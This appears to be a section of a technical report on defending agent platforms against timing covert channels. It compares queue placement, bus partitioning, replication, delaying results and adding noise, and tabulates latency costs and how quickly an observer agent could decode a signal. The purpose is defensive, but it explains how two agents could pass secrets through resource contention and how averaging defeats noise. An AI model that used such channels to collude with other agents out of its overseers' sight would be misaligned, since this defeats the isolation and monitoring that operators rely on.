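How often a platform should reassign agents to queues depends on the secret it is protecting. If it assigns each agent only once, nine pairs in ten never share a queue, but the tenth has a channel at full speed. If it reassigns agents for every job, every pair has a slow channel. Slow channels may be preferable when the secret is a large archive, but when it is a single damaging fact, it is better for most pairs to have no channel at all. An operator who knows which agents must not communicate can do better than either approach by putting them in different queues.

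Gray proposed a related scheme for the memory bus, called probabilistic partitioning. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides whether the processors compete for the bus or take turns in fixed time slices. Assuming 100 distinguishable signals and no other traffic, he calculated that the channel carries just under 700 bits a second if the processors always compete. As they spend less time competing, the capacity falls almost in proportion. The maximum bus bandwidth available to any one processor also changes in proportion, so the designer can see how much performance is lost with each reduction in channel capacity. Gray didn't build the scheme, and it needed special hardware. A model gateway could switch between shared and fixed quotas in software, because it already handles every request.

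Placement can also be combined with replication. *Mitigating Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch* (Li, Gao and Reiter) describes a system that runs three copies of each virtual machine, each among different neighbours, and uses the timing of events across all three. One bad neighbour then affects only one copy. This would be expensive for agents, and awkward because three copies of a model may choose different actions.

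### What delays cost on an agent platform

Delays matter less when the work is already slow. The 20-millisecond ticks of fuzzy time could matter to a database, but they would add little to the several seconds an agent waits for a model. The table shows how much time releasing results every ten seconds would add to some assumed workloads, if results become ready at random moments within each interval.

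| Work | Time without the delay | Average added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply in a chat | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 167% |
| One step of an agent's task | 30 seconds | 5 seconds | 17% |
| A task of 40 such steps | 20 minutes | 200 seconds | 17% |
| A 20-minute task, with only the final result held | 20 minutes | 5 seconds | 0.4% |

A person in a chat would find the first delay irritating, but the added time may not matter for batch work, such as a report that finishes at three in the morning and isn't read before nine. The last row protects only against an observer who sees just the final result, although its tradeoff looks the best. In the running example, the observer is B, which can notice a slow tool call in the middle of its task, so the gateway has to delay every step that B can time.

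Delaying a finished result doesn't occupy a worker, unlike an unused reserved share, but it keeps the agent's sandbox in memory for longer. Zheng and colleagues measured the sandbox's memory use between tool calls at about 185 megabytes. If the agent also holds a lock or an open transaction while it waits, the delay can create more contention.

*AgenticOS* proposes timing defenses of this kind for agents. It would group their outside requests into fixed time windows and send outputs in fixed-size blocks, filling incomplete blocks with random data. Sensitive outputs would also have to fit a template. Fixed windows may add latency, according to the paper, which doesn't specify their length or include measurements of the delay or the remaining leakage. The design also includes calls that let an agent read a trusted clock and its remaining resource budget. If that budget depended on what other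 agents had used, B could read A's signal from it without timing anything.

Metere's filter for outgoing messages can delay them by a random amount or release them at a constant rate. He says that the random delay has lower overhead but that only a constant rate reliably closes a timing channel. Keeping the rate constant requires filler messages when the agent has nothing to send. Neither measure affects contention inside the platform.

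### Noise on top of an incomplete partition

Adding noise is most useful after partitioning resources has made the signal small. Suppose separate workers and quotas have removed the large delays, but A can still slow B slightly by flooding the gateway. The table uses the earlier averaging formula, with normally distributed noise of five seconds and one observation per minute.

| Delay A can cause | Time until B is wrong only 2% of the time | How often B is right after one hour |
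|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 minute | Nearly always |
| 1 second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 78% |
| 0.1 seconds | 28 days | 53% |

Noise does little to slow a sender that can cause long delays. If A can add only a tenth of a second, B does little better than chance even after an hour of listening. Cutting the signal to a tenth means B needs 100 times as many observations, so limiting the delay A can cause usually works better than adding more noise. Ending tasks after an hour or limiting how often B can make requests also helps, because B then has fewer observations to average. If the partition is complete, noise delays responses without making the system more secure.

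The noise also helps with detection. A sender that has to repeat each signal hundreds of times leaves hundreds of bursts in the telemetry, and the statistical tests described earlier need that repetition. The platform should therefore record the true time of each event and every delay it adds, and hide both from the agents, because an agent that could read the delays could subtract them.
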